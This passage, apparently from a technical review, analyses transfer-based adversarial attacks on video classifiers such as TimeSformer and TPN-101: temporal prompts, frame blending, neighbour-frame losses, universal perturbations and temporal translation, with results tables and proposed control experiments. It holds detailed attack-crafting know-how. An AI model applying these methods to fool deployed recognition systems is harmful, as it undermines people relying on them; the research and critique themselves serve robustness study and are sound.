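SSv2 offers a direct test of the prediction that temporal prompts should strengthen the attack most where the target needs motion. The gain $G$ is the accuracy that the prompts take away, divided by the target's clean accuracy. The table gives $G$ in percent for TimeSformer, calculated from the published results and averaged over the five surrogates.

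| Attack | Kinetics-400 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| MIM | 13.6 | 10.8 |
| DIM | 16.7 | 11.8 |

Three of the four attacks gained less on SSv2 than on Kinetics-400, and the fourth, PGD, gained slightly more. Measuring the gains relative to the accuracy left by the unprompted attack supports the prediction no better. With DINO and DIM, prompts remove 31% of that remaining accuracy on Kinetics-400 and 30% on SSv2. With DeiT-B, they remove 30% and 31%. Against the 3D ResNet, DINO's prompts remove 34% on Kinetics-400 but only 12% on SSv2.

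The largest relative gain is on HMDB-51, where DINO's prompts cut TimeSformer's remaining accuracy by 68%. Although HMDB-51 consists of human movements, this gain is hard to attribute to the order of events, because the prompted DINO model recognised the actions slightly better with the frames shuffled (46.1%) than in order (45.1%).

The prompts may have failed the SSv2 test because they learned so little there, since prompted DeiT-B classifies only 17.5% of the clips correctly. A surrogate that could recognise the movements might gain more on SSv2. That would support the general idea that motion helps an attacker, but not the claim that these prompts supplied it. The attack removes about 30% of the remaining accuracy both on a dataset it has partly learned and on one it has hardly learned, so it probably relies on something other than recognising the movement.

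### The case for motion

The best evidence against a pure label explanation comes from targets that are not video models. Naseer and colleagues also attacked a multi-view network, which identifies an object from several pictures taken around it. They used ModelNet40, a collection of 3D object models, rendered once as depth maps and once as shaded pictures. The attacker again had the labels and the target's training data. With prompts, DeiT-B correctly classified 90.1% of the depth maps and 88.2% of the shaded pictures.

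The prompts made almost no difference on the still views. Under DIM, they lowered the target's accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on depth maps and 0.1 on shaded pictures, compared with 12.7 points for TimeSformer on Kinetics-400. So labels and training data do not guarantee a gain, and CLIP's weak results on video suggest the same. An attack that benefited from movement should lose its advantage on still views.

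However, the multi-view network is convolutional, and the gain was also smaller on the other convolutional target, the 3D ResNet, where it averaged 6.5 points on Kinetics-400. Rendered objects also look quite different from the photographs the surrogates were trained on. A multi-view transformer would be a better comparison with TimeSformer. If prompts gave no improvement on that either, the motion explanation would be much stronger.

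More prompts also make the attack stronger. With DeiT-B and DIM, TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400 falls from 40.6% with 8 prompts to 38.7% with 16 and 23.1% with 32. Naseer and colleagues take this as a sign that more temporal information improves transfer.

Each prompt stands for one frame, so adding prompts also adds frames in training. The paper doesn't report an unprompted attack with 16 or 32 frames for comparison, or clean accuracy for targets that receive longer clips. It also doesn't report how many frames the target received in these tests. If TimeSformer, set up for eight frames, had to classify 32, it might have made more mistakes even without a perturbation.

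The results are also oddly uneven, with accuracy falling by 1.9 points from 8 to 16 frames and by 15.6 points from 16 to 32. A steady benefit from seeing more of the action would not obviously produce such a jump, but some other change in the set-up at 32 frames could.

The results across datasets don't consistently support the motion explanation either. In attacks from DeiT-B, raising the number of prompts from 8 to 32 cuts TimeSformer's remaining accuracy by 61% on UCF-101 but only 38% on SSv2. DINO fits the motion explanation better, with cuts of 33% on UCF-101 and 47% on SSv2.

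Naseer and colleagues also present attention maps made with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate which parts of the input reach a given token. In their examples, the temporal class token attends mainly to the action across the frames, while the original image model's class token attends more widely.

These maps compare a token trained to recognise actions with one trained to recognise ImageNet objects or, for DINO, trained without labels. A token trained on single frames with action labels would probably also attend to the person holding the bow. To connect the maps with motion, one would need to show that they change when the video is static, and that they change more than the maps of a token trained on single frames.

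The published pictures of the perturbations, which change from frame to frame, have the same limitation, since a frame-by-frame attack also produces different patterns whenever the frames differ. A clip that repeats one frame would be a better test, because any change in the pattern would have to come from the model or the attack's random choices.

### What full fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning usually makes the image model a worse surrogate, and it weakens DINO much more than DeiT-B. The table shows TimeSformer's accuracy in percent under the DIM attack. The fine-tuned models include the temporal prompts.

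| Surrogate and dataset | No prompts | Prompts, fine-tuned model | Prompts, frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, UCF-101 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 45.2 |
| DINO, HMDB-51 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| DeiT-B, UCF-101 | 75.9 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| DeiT-B, HMDB-51 | 28.8 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

Naseer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning overwrites the image features that the cosine term exploits. If so, both terms of the loss depend on features reshaped by training on the same action labels. The two terms then probably push the pixels in more similar directions, and the perturbation can overfit to the fine-tuned model.

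The explanation also accounts for the smaller loss with DeiT-B. DINO learned without labels, so training it on action labels replaces features that training on labels would not have produced. DeiT-B had already learned from labels, so fine-tuning should make less difference to the kind of features it has.

On this view, a frozen model has the advantage of a two-member ensemble within one network. Naseer and colleagues similarly say that image and video representations complement each other. This explanation doesn't require the video representation to capture motion. A classifier trained on single frames with action labels might complement the ImageNet features just as well.

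The results also give a rough idea of how much success depends on the original image features. The fine-tuned DeiT-B keeps 81% of the gain on UCF-101 and all of it on HMDB-51, while the fine-tuned DINO keeps 44% and 60%, respectively. DINO's success therefore seems to depend about equally on its pre-trained features and on training on the target's data, while DeiT-B's seems to depend mostly on that training.

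If a lack of temporal knowledge limited transfer, attacks from the fine-tuned models would probably transfer best, since those models recognise the actions better. Those attacks do not transfer best, but this is only weak evidence against motion as the explanation, because the better recognition might come entirely from appearance.

### The missing control

The experiments lack a surrogate that has the labels and the target's training data but no information about change between frames. The table lists the possible steps between the two published attacks. In each new version, the attacker would keep the cosine term on the image class token.

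| Surrogate | Action labels | Exchange between frames | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, cosine term only | no | none | published |
| Image model with an action head on single frames | yes | none | missing |
| Prompts trained on eight copies of one frame | yes | no change to learn from | missing |
| Prompts trained on shuffled clips | yes | change, but no reliable order | missing |
| Prompts trained on ordinary clips | yes | change and order | published |

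The image model with an action head is the simplest of these and the first to try. The attacker would freeze DeiT-B, train a small classifier on its class token with the Kinetics-400 labels, and attack the frames one at a time. The result for TimeSformer should fall between the published 57.8% and 40.6%. A result near 40.6% would mean that labels explain the whole gain and the prompts are unnecessary, while one near 57.8% would mean that labels alone explain none of it.

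Training the prompts on repeated frames keeps the rest of the design the same, including the number of trained parameters and the route of the gradients. But a model trained only on clips of eight identical frames will receive eight different ones during the attack, and this unfamiliar input could weaken it for reasons unrelated to motion. The attacker could instead train on ordinary clips and prevent the trainable block from comparing patches in different frames. The frozen transformer would still compare the finished prompts with each other, so a strict version would have to block those comparisons too.

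Training on shuffled clips would probably change little here, because the existing models already make almost no use of frame order. The test would be more informative with a surrogate such as AIM, which classifies most SSv2 actions correctly and presumably relies on frame order to do so.

An attacker could also replace the clip's true label with the prompted model's prediction. This would separate the value of knowing the label during the attack from the value of having trained on the target's data. It would also make the attack more realistic, with little extra effort. With DeiT-B, the prediction is right about four times in five on UCF-101, but only about one time in six on SSv2.

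These controls all take little compute. The main experiments needed only two GPUs for the smaller datasets, and a frozen image model with an action head needs less training than the prompts do.

There seems to be no independent replication of the temporal-prompt results either. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) say that incompatible code makes results on video robustness hard to reproduce, and they provide a common test bench with 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks. It includes TimeSformer and the momentum attack but not the temporal-prompt attack, though others can add new attacks without rewriting the evaluation. Their published tests use 100 clips from Kinetics-400, with a sampling error of about 5 points. That would be enough to check whether prompts improve transfer from DeiT-B by about 17 points, but separating the effect of labels from that of motion would take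 a sample closer to the original 1,500.

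## Losses and gradients that link the frames

An attacker can also link the frames without training anything. I2V's loss is a sum with one term per frame, so the attacker only needs to add terms that contain two frames. The attack uses the downloaded image model unchanged and needs neither action labels nor the target's training data. Access to those labels and data makes the results for temporal prompts hard to interpret, but it cannot explain a gain here. Extra computation or settings chosen by looking at the targets could still explain one.

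*Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023) extends I2V with two terms that link the frames. One requires the perturbations to work when frames are blended, and the other increases the difference between neighbouring perturbed frames.

### Blending pairs of frames

In I2V, each perturbation only has to disturb its own frame. Wang, Guo and Wang mix several clean frames into a picture $u$ and mix the perturbed frames in the same proportions into a picture $v$:

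$$u = \sum_i \alpha_i x^i, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i (x^i + \delta^i), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

They then minimise the average cosine between the features of the two pictures over many such mixtures:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(g_l(u),\, g_l(v)\big)\big].$$

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the mixture is a single frame and the loss is the same as I2V's. In practice, the attack blends two frames at a time with weights of ½ and uses three random combinations. Three pairs for a whole 32-frame clip would include at most six frames, so the number probably refers to three partners for each frame. The features of the clean blends never change, so the attacker computes them once and stores them.

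If a pixel has the value 100 in one frame and 140 in another, the clean blend is 120. The table shows how three choices of perturbation affect this blend at a budget of 16.

| Perturbation in the two frames | Perturbed pixels | Blend | Change in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16, +16 | 116, 156 | 136 | +16 |
| +16, 0 | 116, 140 | 128 | +8 |
| +16, −16 | 116, 124 | 120 | 0 |

Opposite perturbations cancel in the blend, so they do nothing to lower the loss. Perturbations that agree keep their full strength. The gradients lead to the same conclusion. For a blend of frames $i$ and $j$ with loss $\ell$,

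$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta^i} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta^j},$$

so both frames receive exactly the same gradient. Each frame also appears in blends with other partners, and its total gradient differs somewhat from theirs. Still, blending should make the perturbations more alike across the clip. Shared patterns survive averaging over time, which may be one reason why blending helps.

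Wang, Guo and Wang offer another explanation. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, blending produced larger gradients than I2V and a larger loss on the unseen NL-101. The larger loss is good evidence of transfer. But Adam takes steps of about the same size whether the gradients are large or small, so the larger gradients explain little, and the direction of the steps must have improved.

The attack does not use the order of the frames. It picks the frames it blends in at random from the whole clip, so shuffling the clip first would not change the set of possible blends. Each blended-in frame acts as a random disturbance, much like the resizing in DIM, and a perturbation that still works despite it is less specific to one image.

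Mixing also works on photographs. Li and colleagues tested Admix, which attacks image classifiers by mixing each picture with another one. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, their results average to a success rate of 44.9% for MIM and 66.9% for Admix across three unseen image models.

Wang, Guo and Wang argue that mixing the frames of one video differs from mixing unrelated images. An attacker could test this by blending each frame with frames from other videos. If the success rate stayed the same, the benefit would come from mixing in general. Both versions of the attack would also use the same amount of computation, unlike in the published comparison with I2V, which processes one picture per frame at each step instead of several blends.

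Extra computation does not seem to matter much beyond a certain point. With VGG-16 on Kinetics-400, the success rate was 65.7% with two combinations and 66.0% with either three or four. Blending three frames instead of two gave 64.5%.

### Pushing neighbouring frames apart

The other term compares each perturbed frame with the next one:

$$L_L = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \cos\big(g_l(x^i + \delta^i),\ g_l(x^{i+1} + \delta^{i+1})\big).$$

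The attacker minimises $L_G + \lambda L_L$ with λ set to 0.01. Neighbouring frames of a real video look alike. Wang, Guo and Wang reason that a video model relies on this similarity to follow movement, so lowering it should remove useful temporal cues.

If two neighbouring clean frames both have the features (1, 0, 0), the I2V loss is equally low whether the attack moves both to (0, 1, 0) or moves one to (0, 1, 0) and the other to (0, 0, 1). The neighbour cosine is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With the added term, the attack can therefore select among perturbations that damage single frames equally, without reducing that damage, as long as the features have enough dimensions.

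Unlike blending, this term depends on which frames are next to each other, so shuffling the clip changes it. Reversing the clip doesn't change it, because the cosine is the same in either order. The term therefore gives the attacker some information about continuity but none about the direction of movement.

Even with a weight of 0.01, the neighbour term may strongly influence the first step, when I2V's own cosine gives almost no gradient. The cosine between two different frames is below its maximum, so it has a usable gradient from the start. If this is how the term helps, starting I2V from a random pattern might help as much.

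When a clip has no movement and its frames have identical perturbations, the cosine similarity between neighbouring frames is 1, where the term's gradient is zero. Random blending avoids this by giving the frames slightly different perturbations, which could explain why the two terms work better together.

The attacker has to measure continuity with an image model and hope that the video model would give similar results. To check this, Wang, Guo and Wang compared the neighbour similarities that four image models and TPN-101 computed for 400 clean clips. The average correlation with TPN-101 was 0.997 for ResNet-101, 0.941 for VGG-16, 0.933 for SqueezeNet and 0.913 for AlexNet. High values are expected because any reasonable measure will find less similarity where the camera moves or the scene changes. Similarities computed from raw pixels might correlate well too, but the comparison did not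 include that baseline.

### What each term contributes

Wang, Guo and Wang tested each term alone and both together, against the same six targets that Wei and colleagues used. The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The I2V rates come from their own rerun of that attack.

| Surrogate and dataset | I2V | With blending | With neighbour term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Kinetics-400 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
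| ResNet-101, Kinetics-400 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| SqueezeNet, Kinetics-400 | 55.4 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| VGG-16, Kinetics-400 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 70.0 |
| AlexNet, UCF-101 | 39.4 | 41.6 | 43.1 | 45.9 |
| ResNet-101, UCF-101 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| SqueezeNet, UCF-101 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16, UCF-101 | 36.6 | 44.1 | 38.6 | 46.7 |

The success rate rises most for VGG-16 on Kinetics-400, by 13.6 points. (The paper's main results give 69.5% rather than 70.0% for the full attack.) Blending alone accounts for 9.6 of those points and ignores frame order, so most of this gain need not come from temporal cues. Averaged over the four surrogates, blending alone adds 4.9 points on Kinetics-400 and the neighbour term alone adds 1.2.

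The neighbour term does better on UCF-101, where it adds 3.1 points on average and beats blending with both AlexNet and ResNet-101. This may be because the frames in the UCF-101 clips are more closely spaced, which probably makes neighbouring frames more alike and gives the term more similarity to break.

With SqueezeNet, the neighbour term lowered the success rate on Kinetics-400 by 0.6 points. Wang, Guo and Wang point out that SqueezeNet's neighbour similarities match those of a 3D ResNet less closely than ResNet-101's do. But the term helped AlexNet on both datasets, although AlexNet's similarities match those of TPN-101 even less closely. The drop with SqueezeNet is small enough to be due to chance.

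Some of the other effects could also be chance. The rerun of the same I2V attack differs from the original results by up to 1.2 points on Kinetics-400 and 3.3 on UCF-101, averaged over the targets. The neighbour term's gain also depends heavily on its weight, λ. With VGG-16 on Kinetics-400, adding the term at λ = 0.01 raised the success rate from 56.4% to 58.8%, but the rate was 56.3% at both 0.1 and 0.001. Finding the right value took measurements on the targets, as it did for I2V's settings.

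Adding the neighbour term to blending improved all eight results by 1.0 to 5.3 points, which is the best evidence for the term. It probably has a small but real benefit, at least for surrogates of this kind.

With all four surrogates and both terms, the attack had a success rate of 82.29% on Kinetics-400, compared with 78.83% for the rerun of the I2V ensemble. Most of the gain was against the two Non-local networks, and the success rate against TPN-101 fell from 87.75% to 86.50%.

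Choosing a better image model can raise the success rate as much as adding the two new terms. Plain I2V with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, had an average success rate of 81.69%. Adding the neighbour term raised this to 82.00%, blending alone gave 82.63%, and both together gave 84.00%. The average probably covers all six targets, since none of them uses DenseNet's architecture. If so, replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-121 adds about 25 percentage points to I2V, far more than the two terms add to either model.

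### A universal perturbation from photographs

*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar neighbour loss in a much harder setting, where the attacker has only still images. The universal perturbation is a sequence of 32 patterns, $\delta^1, \dots, \delta^{32}$, which the attacker adds to successive frames, repeating the sequence until the clip ends.

One method compares neighbouring frames without a video by making a pseudo-video from a single photograph $x$. It adds each perturbation pattern in turn to $x$ and treats the results as frames. The scene never moves, so every difference between the frames comes from the perturbation.

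The loss for pattern $n$ has two parts. The adversarial part compares the perturbed photograph with $K$ noisy copies of the original:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(g_l(x + \eta_k),\ g_l(x + \delta^n)\big),$$

where each $\eta_k$ is random noise within the same budget as the perturbation. The temporal part compares it with neighbouring frames of the pseudo-video:

$$L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_{j \in J} \cos\big(g_l(x + \delta^n),\ g_l(x + \delta^{n+j})\big), \qquad J = \{-2, -1, 1, 2\}.$$

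The attacker minimises the sum of the two, with $K = 4$. Noisy references are meant to keep the patterns from overfitting to the training photographs. They also make the task usefully harder, because the patterns must change the features in a direction that random noise of the same strength does not.

Training uses ten ImageNet pictures from each of the 1,000 classes. The attacker updates one pattern per picture, cycling through the patterns, so one pass through the 10,000 pictures updates each pattern about 312 times. I2V needs about as many updates in total to attack five clips, although each update here involves more pictures. After training, attacking another video only requires adding the patterns to it.

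Kim and colleagues compared their attack with universal versions of I2V and four image attacks: MIM, DIM, a translation-invariant attack that approximates the gradients of shifted images, and a scale-invariant attack that uses scaled copies. The table gives average success rates in percent over six video targets, with ImageNet photographs as the only source data. The UCF-101 results are from their supplement.

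| Surrogate and target dataset | Best of the four image attacks | Universal I2V | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, Kinetics-400 | 63.83 | 65.90 | 79.31 |
| VGG-16, Kinetics-400 | 54.04 | 52.06 | 73.41 |
| SqueezeNet, Kinetics-400 | 59.87 | 59.99 | 64.83 |
| ResNet-101, UCF-101 | 25.33 | 30.48 | 51.96 |
| VGG-16, UCF-101 | 21.25 | 15.46 | 42.85 |
| SqueezeNet, UCF-101 | 27.49 | 20.88 | 27.64 |

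The new attack wins by a wide margin with ResNet-101 and VGG-16 as surrogates, but with SqueezeNet on UCF-101 it only ties with the translation-invariant attack, which has no temporal term. The neighbour term of Wang, Guo and Wang also helped least with SqueezeNet. SqueezeNet's features may capture changes between frames poorly, but neither study tested this directly.

Training on video frames instead of photographs made almost no difference. With ResNet-101 and frames from UCF-101, the success rate was 79.16% on Kinetics-400 and 51.12% on UCF-101. The attack uses one frame per video, so neither type of training data contains real motion.

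### What the success rate includes

These rates probably include clips that the targets misclassified before the attack. Kim and colleagues define success as the share of perturbed clips that get a wrong label, and they do not mention excluding clips that were already misclassified. Their weakest results suggest that they kept these clips, because the success rates are close to the targets' error rates on clean clips. On UCF-101, several ineffective perturbations have success rates of 5.5% to 7.0% against TPN-101, which mislabels 6.4% of clean clips. For TPN-50, the lowest success rate is 8.2% and the clean error is 8.3%.

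The six targets have an average clean accuracy of 71.4% on Kinetics-400, so an attack that had no effect would still appear to succeed on almost 29% of clips if the success rates include the targets' existing errors. In that case, universal I2V with ResNet-101 lowers accuracy from 71.4% to 34.1%, a loss of 52% of the correct answers, and the new attack lowers it to 20.7%, a loss of 71%. On UCF-101, the corresponding losses are 23% and 47%. Measured this way, the new attack's advantage over I2V is still large, and somewhat larger than the difference in success rates.

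The 79.31% is not comparable with the 79.58% that Wang, Guo and Wang report for ResNet-101 on the same dataset, because they tested only clips that every target had first classified correctly. The two figures therefore don't show that a universal perturbation works as well as one made for each clip.

### Separating the temporal loss from the noise

Unlike universal I2V, the new attack uses both the random noise and the temporal loss, so the 13.4-point gain with ResNet-101 cannot be credited to the temporal loss alone. Kim and colleagues varied the two separately on UCF-101. Without the temporal loss, four noisy copies ($K = 4$) worked best. They then kept $K = 4$ and tried different sets of neighbours, of which two on each side worked best.

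They also compared two versions that used the same amount of computation, one with six noisy copies and no neighbours, and the other with four noisy copies and one neighbour on each side. They report that the version with neighbours was significantly better. This is good evidence that the temporal loss does something that more noise does not, though the comparison favoured the version with neighbours because six noisy copies was already more than the best number. They chose both settings by measuring success on the targets.

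Kim and colleagues do not report results for the temporal loss without the noise. They note that the temporal loss cannot fully replace the adversarial loss. For example, an attack that changed every second frame and left the others clean would make neighbouring frames differ greatly, but half of the clip would still show the action undisturbed. The temporal loss could, however, be combined with a plain I2V loss that uses a single clean reference, to show how much it adds to I2V.

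Kim and colleagues found that starting the sequence up to eight frames later did not affect the success rate. They present this as robustness, and it helps an attacker who cannot control when a clip begins. The result is also to be expected, because the patterns were made from still photographs and have no connection to the timing of any movement.

In the other, more informative test, the attack worked about as well when it used only the first two patterns, alternating them for the whole clip. Whatever the temporal loss contributes, it does not require a long or elaborate sequence. The next step would be to repeat a single pattern, since the shortest sequence tested had two.

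Even a large drop in success rate from two patterns to one would have two possible explanations. Alternating patterns A and B produces flicker, but it also gives the attacker two chances, because a target that A doesn't fool may still be fooled by the frames that contain B. Showing A throughout the first half of the clip and B throughout the second would separate these explanations, because the clip would contain the same patterns in the same amounts but change only once. If the success rate stayed about as high, flicker would not explain the drop.

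Neither the universal attack nor the attack by Wang, Guo and Wang has results on SSv2, so it is impossible to check whether neighbour losses help more against targets that depend on frame order.

### Should the frames differ or agree?

Li and colleagues object to neighbour losses of this kind. If the attack pushes the features of neighbouring frames apart, they argue, the gradients of those frames may point in very different or even opposite directions. The perturbation then makes less progress towards a wrong label. Their own attack adds a term that rewards agreement,

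$$L_{\text{tgc}} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \cos\big(g^t, g^{t+1}\big),$$

where $g^t$ here is the gradient of the attack's main loss for frame $t$, not a feature vector.

They tested it on UCF-101 with video models as surrogates. Removing the term lowered the average success rate across their twelve surrogate-target pairs from 66.3% to 55.5%, and using five times the chosen weight lowered it to 42.8%. Some agreement evidently helps, but too much reduces the success rate. They again chose the best weight by measuring results on the target models.

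The experiments differ in too many ways to show that the neighbour loss pushes in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues use labels, surrogates that process motion, and an added background picture that they choose partly by its effect on target models. Lu and colleagues, who also use video models as surrogates, report better transfer with a loss that breaks continuity between frames.

The results from image surrogates partly support Li and colleagues. Blending gives pairs of frames the same gradient, and on Kinetics-400 it helps more than pushing their features apart, but combining the two works best. This may be because the neighbour term has such a small weight that it adds some variation to otherwise similar patterns. That would fit the perturbation limit described earlier, where changes shared by all frames and changes between frames draw on the same 16 levels. The best division between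 them probably depends on the target.

None of these studies reports how similar the finished perturbations are from frame to frame. Comparing that similarity with the success rate, for each attack and target, would help show whether successful perturbations tend to agree or differ across frames. Flicker would probably work better against a target with many motion filters, and a steady pattern against one that mostly averages over time.

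### Perturbations from a generator

In *GCMA*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023) train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per frame and no gradient steps. Unlike a universal perturbation, its output can adapt to what the frame shows.

According to Gao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on GCMA, the method trains its generator on ImageNet with an image model as the surrogate. Two additions are meant to prepare the generator for video.

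The random motion module warps a photograph, moving parts of it to new positions, which can imitate the change from one frame to the next. According to Li and colleagues, the attack compares the features of warped clean pictures with those of their perturbed versions. If a cup moves four pixels to the right, for example, a generator trained on both positions has to produce a perturbation that works in each. The pseudo-video by Kim and colleagues does almost the reverse, keeping the scene still and changing the perturbation.

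The other addition is a temporal consistency loss on intermediate features. Judging by its name, it presumably rewards perturbations whose effect stays stable while the picture moves, which would place GCMA closer to Li and colleagues than to Kim and colleagues. The generator can learn from random warps to cope with displacement, which may be useful even against a target that ignores the order of frames. But it cannot learn from them which movements belong to which actions, since a photograph of an archer does not show how the arm moves next.

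A fair test of the motion module would compare it with ordinary image augmentation. Random shifts, crops and resizing also move objects around, and attackers used them on photographs long before anyone applied them to video. A generator trained with these augmentations but without artificial motion would show whether imitating video adds anything.

Zhang, Sun and Fang (2026) combine a generator with a universal perturbation in *A temporal-aware generative network for cross-modal video universal adversarial perturbation generation*. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) keeps I2V's focus on the features of single frames but replaces the image classifier with a model that handles both images and text.

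## Image models and video models compared as surrogates

Most published comparisons don't show that attackers with a video model do better than attackers with only image models. A video model should help, because its gradients can take motion into account, but perturbations made on one video classifier often have little effect on another, even when both were trained on the same clips.

Wei and colleagues measured this in the supplement to their I2V paper. They used three video models as surrogates for attacks from image research, then tested the perturbed clips on four video models of other architectures. The table gives average success rates in percent. TAP is an older image attack that pushes the surrogate's intermediate features away from their clean values. The last row is calculated from the published I2V results for the same four targets as the rest of its column.

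| Attack | NL-101, UCF-101 | SlowFast-101, UCF-101 | TPN-101, UCF-101 | NL-101, Kinetics-400 | SlowFast-101, Kinetics-400 | TPN-101, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 29.70 | 40.35 | 52.97 | 41.31 | 46.93 | 58.87 |
| I-FGSM | 7.67 | 9.16 | 17.07 | 10.93 | 11.62 | 18.37 |
| MIM | 22.03 | 30.45 | 48.27 | 33.43 | 36.25 | 52.12 |
| TAP | 33.42 | 42.57 | 57.67 | 43.81 | 50.87 | 62.62 |
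| I2V from ResNet-101 instead | 60.14 | 66.08 | 59.90 | 82.31 | 74.56 | 68.13 |

The image model does best in every column, but its lead over TAP from TPN-101 is only 2.2 points on UCF-101 and 5.5 on Kinetics-400. TAP, which also attacks features, is the best of the four video attacks in every column. Part of I2V's advantage may therefore come from attacking features instead of the label, rather than from using an image model. Running I2V's loss on a video model would separate the two effects, but the supplement doesn't include that test.

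FGSM transfers at least three times as well as its iterated version. A clip of 32 frames has about 4.8 million colour values, which gives an iterated attack many ways to overfit to details that only the surrogate has. Iterated attacks also often make smaller changes to the clip, which may reduce transfer too. Adding momentum recovers much of the lost transfer, but it also makes the steps cancel less, so these results don't show how much of the loss comes from overfitting and how much from the smaller changes.

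### Averaging over shifted clips

Wei, Chen and colleagues, who also developed I2V, give a more specific explanation in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2022). They argue that the perturbation overfits to the surrogate's temporal pattern, meaning the moments in a clip that the surrogate relies on. For example, if the surrogate recognises a high jump mainly from the take-off in frames 10 to 14, an iterated attack will concentrate on the surrogate's response to those frames. A target that relies on the landing in frames 24 to 28 may still classify the clip correctly.

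To test this, they ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by their importance to each of six video models, using three measures. The first blanks a frame and records how much the loss rises, the second replaces the frame with the average of its neighbours, and the third uses Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. Rank correlations between different architectures were 0.04 to 0.13 for the two replacement measures and −0.02 to 0.24 for Grad-CAM.

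These low correlations may partly reflect noise. Replacing one frame out of 32 barely changes a clip, so the rankings are probably unstable. Even rankings from the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of the same architecture correlate at only 0.17 to 0.28 on the replacement measures. On the same measures, TPN-101's rankings correlate slightly less with those of other architectures than NL-101's or SlowFast-101's do, yet its perturbations usually transfer best. Differences in which frames matter most to each model may weaken transfer in general, but they don't explain why one video model is a better surrogate than another.

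Temporal translation makes the perturbation less dependent on exact timing. The attacker shifts the clip by up to $L$ frames in each direction, and frames that leave one end re-enter at the other. After computing a gradient for each shifted clip, the attacker shifts the gradients back into line with the original frames and averages them:

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\, S_{-i}\Big(\nabla J\big(f(S_i(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big).$$

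Here $S_i$ shifts a clip by $i$ frames, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. With $L = 7$, each step needs 15 gradients, so ten steps need 150. The weights follow a bell curve, and a clip shifted by seven frames gets about 1% of the unshifted clip's weight.

Temporal translation helps a lot with two of the three surrogates. In the I2V supplement, its success rate on Kinetics-400 is 44.62% with NL-101 and 40.56% with SlowFast-101, compared with about 11% for I-FGSM with either. With TPN-101, the rate rises only from 18.37% to 20.31%. On UCF-101, the rate rises by 5.9 percentage points with NL-101 and 9.7 with SlowFast-101, but falls by 0.7 with TPN-101.

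Keeping neighbouring frames together evidently contributes to the gains, which the extra gradients alone don't explain. In another test with NL-101, Wei and colleagues found that the ten-step attack succeeded on 43.37% of clips when they used small shifts, 23.25% when they moved frames to random positions, and 26.81% when they shifted the whole clip by about half its length.

They infer from the weak result with TPN-101 that this model is less sensitive to temporal patterns, but the reason may be more mechanical. Wang, Guo and Wang note that TPN-101 keeps the same number of frames throughout its computation. In such a network, shifting the clip mostly shifts the gradient by the same amount. Shifting the gradient back then gives nearly the original, so averaging 15 near-copies changes little. In SlowFast, by contrast, the slow pathway reads only some of the frames, so a shift of one frame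 changes which ones it reads.

The abstract of the temporal-translation paper reports average success rates of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101. These averages include targets that differ from the surrogate only in depth, such as NL-50 when the surrogate is NL-101. The supplement excludes such targets, and there the attack has a much lower success rate than one that uses an image model as the surrogate. On Kinetics-400, the attack reaches 44.62% with NL-101 as the surrogate, while I2V reaches 82.31% with ResNet-101 on the same four targets.

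### The strongest attack from each side

Video surrogates do much better when the attacker refines the finished perturbation with ILAF. This method keeps the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts the perturbation to push the surrogate's intermediate features further in the direction they have already moved.

Wei and colleagues compared attacks refined in this way with their ensemble of four image models. The ensemble did better in every comparison except the one with TPN-101 on Kinetics-400. They suggest that Kinetics-400 contains richer motion than UCF-101 and that TPN-101 supplies better temporal information than the other video surrogates.

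This is hard to reconcile with the claim in their other paper that TPN-101 is less sensitive to temporal patterns. Both could be true if the model follows motion well without depending on its exact timing, but neither paper tests that. Motion is also unlikely to decide the outcome on Kinetics-400, since image encoders recognise most of its actions nearly as well as video encoders do.

Wang, Guo and Wang repeated the comparison on Kinetics-400 with DenseNet-121 as the image model. Their attack adds frame blending and the neighbour term to I2V.

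| Surrogate | Attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TPN-101 | MIM | 52.50 |
| TPN-101 | MIM, refined with ILAF | 81.06 |
| TPN-101 | TAP | 67.75 |
| TPN-101 | TAP, refined with ILAF | 82.63 |
| DenseNet-121 | I2V | 81.69 |
| DenseNet-121 | I2V with both added terms | 84.00 |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | I2V with both added terms | 85.50 |

Refining the MIM perturbation adds 28.6 points without changing the surrogate, while the best attack from TPN-101 and the best from DenseNet-121 alone differ by only 1.4 points. Comparing an image model under one attack with a video model under another is therefore little help in judging the models themselves.

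The 1.4-point lead may not be real. With 400 clips, the standard error for a single target is about 1.9 points at these success rates. The averages also probably cover different targets, because they leave out any target that shares the surrogate's architecture. TPN-101 would then be tested only against the Non-local and SlowFast networks, while DenseNet-121 would also be tested against the two TPN networks, which tend to be easy targets for image models on this dataset.

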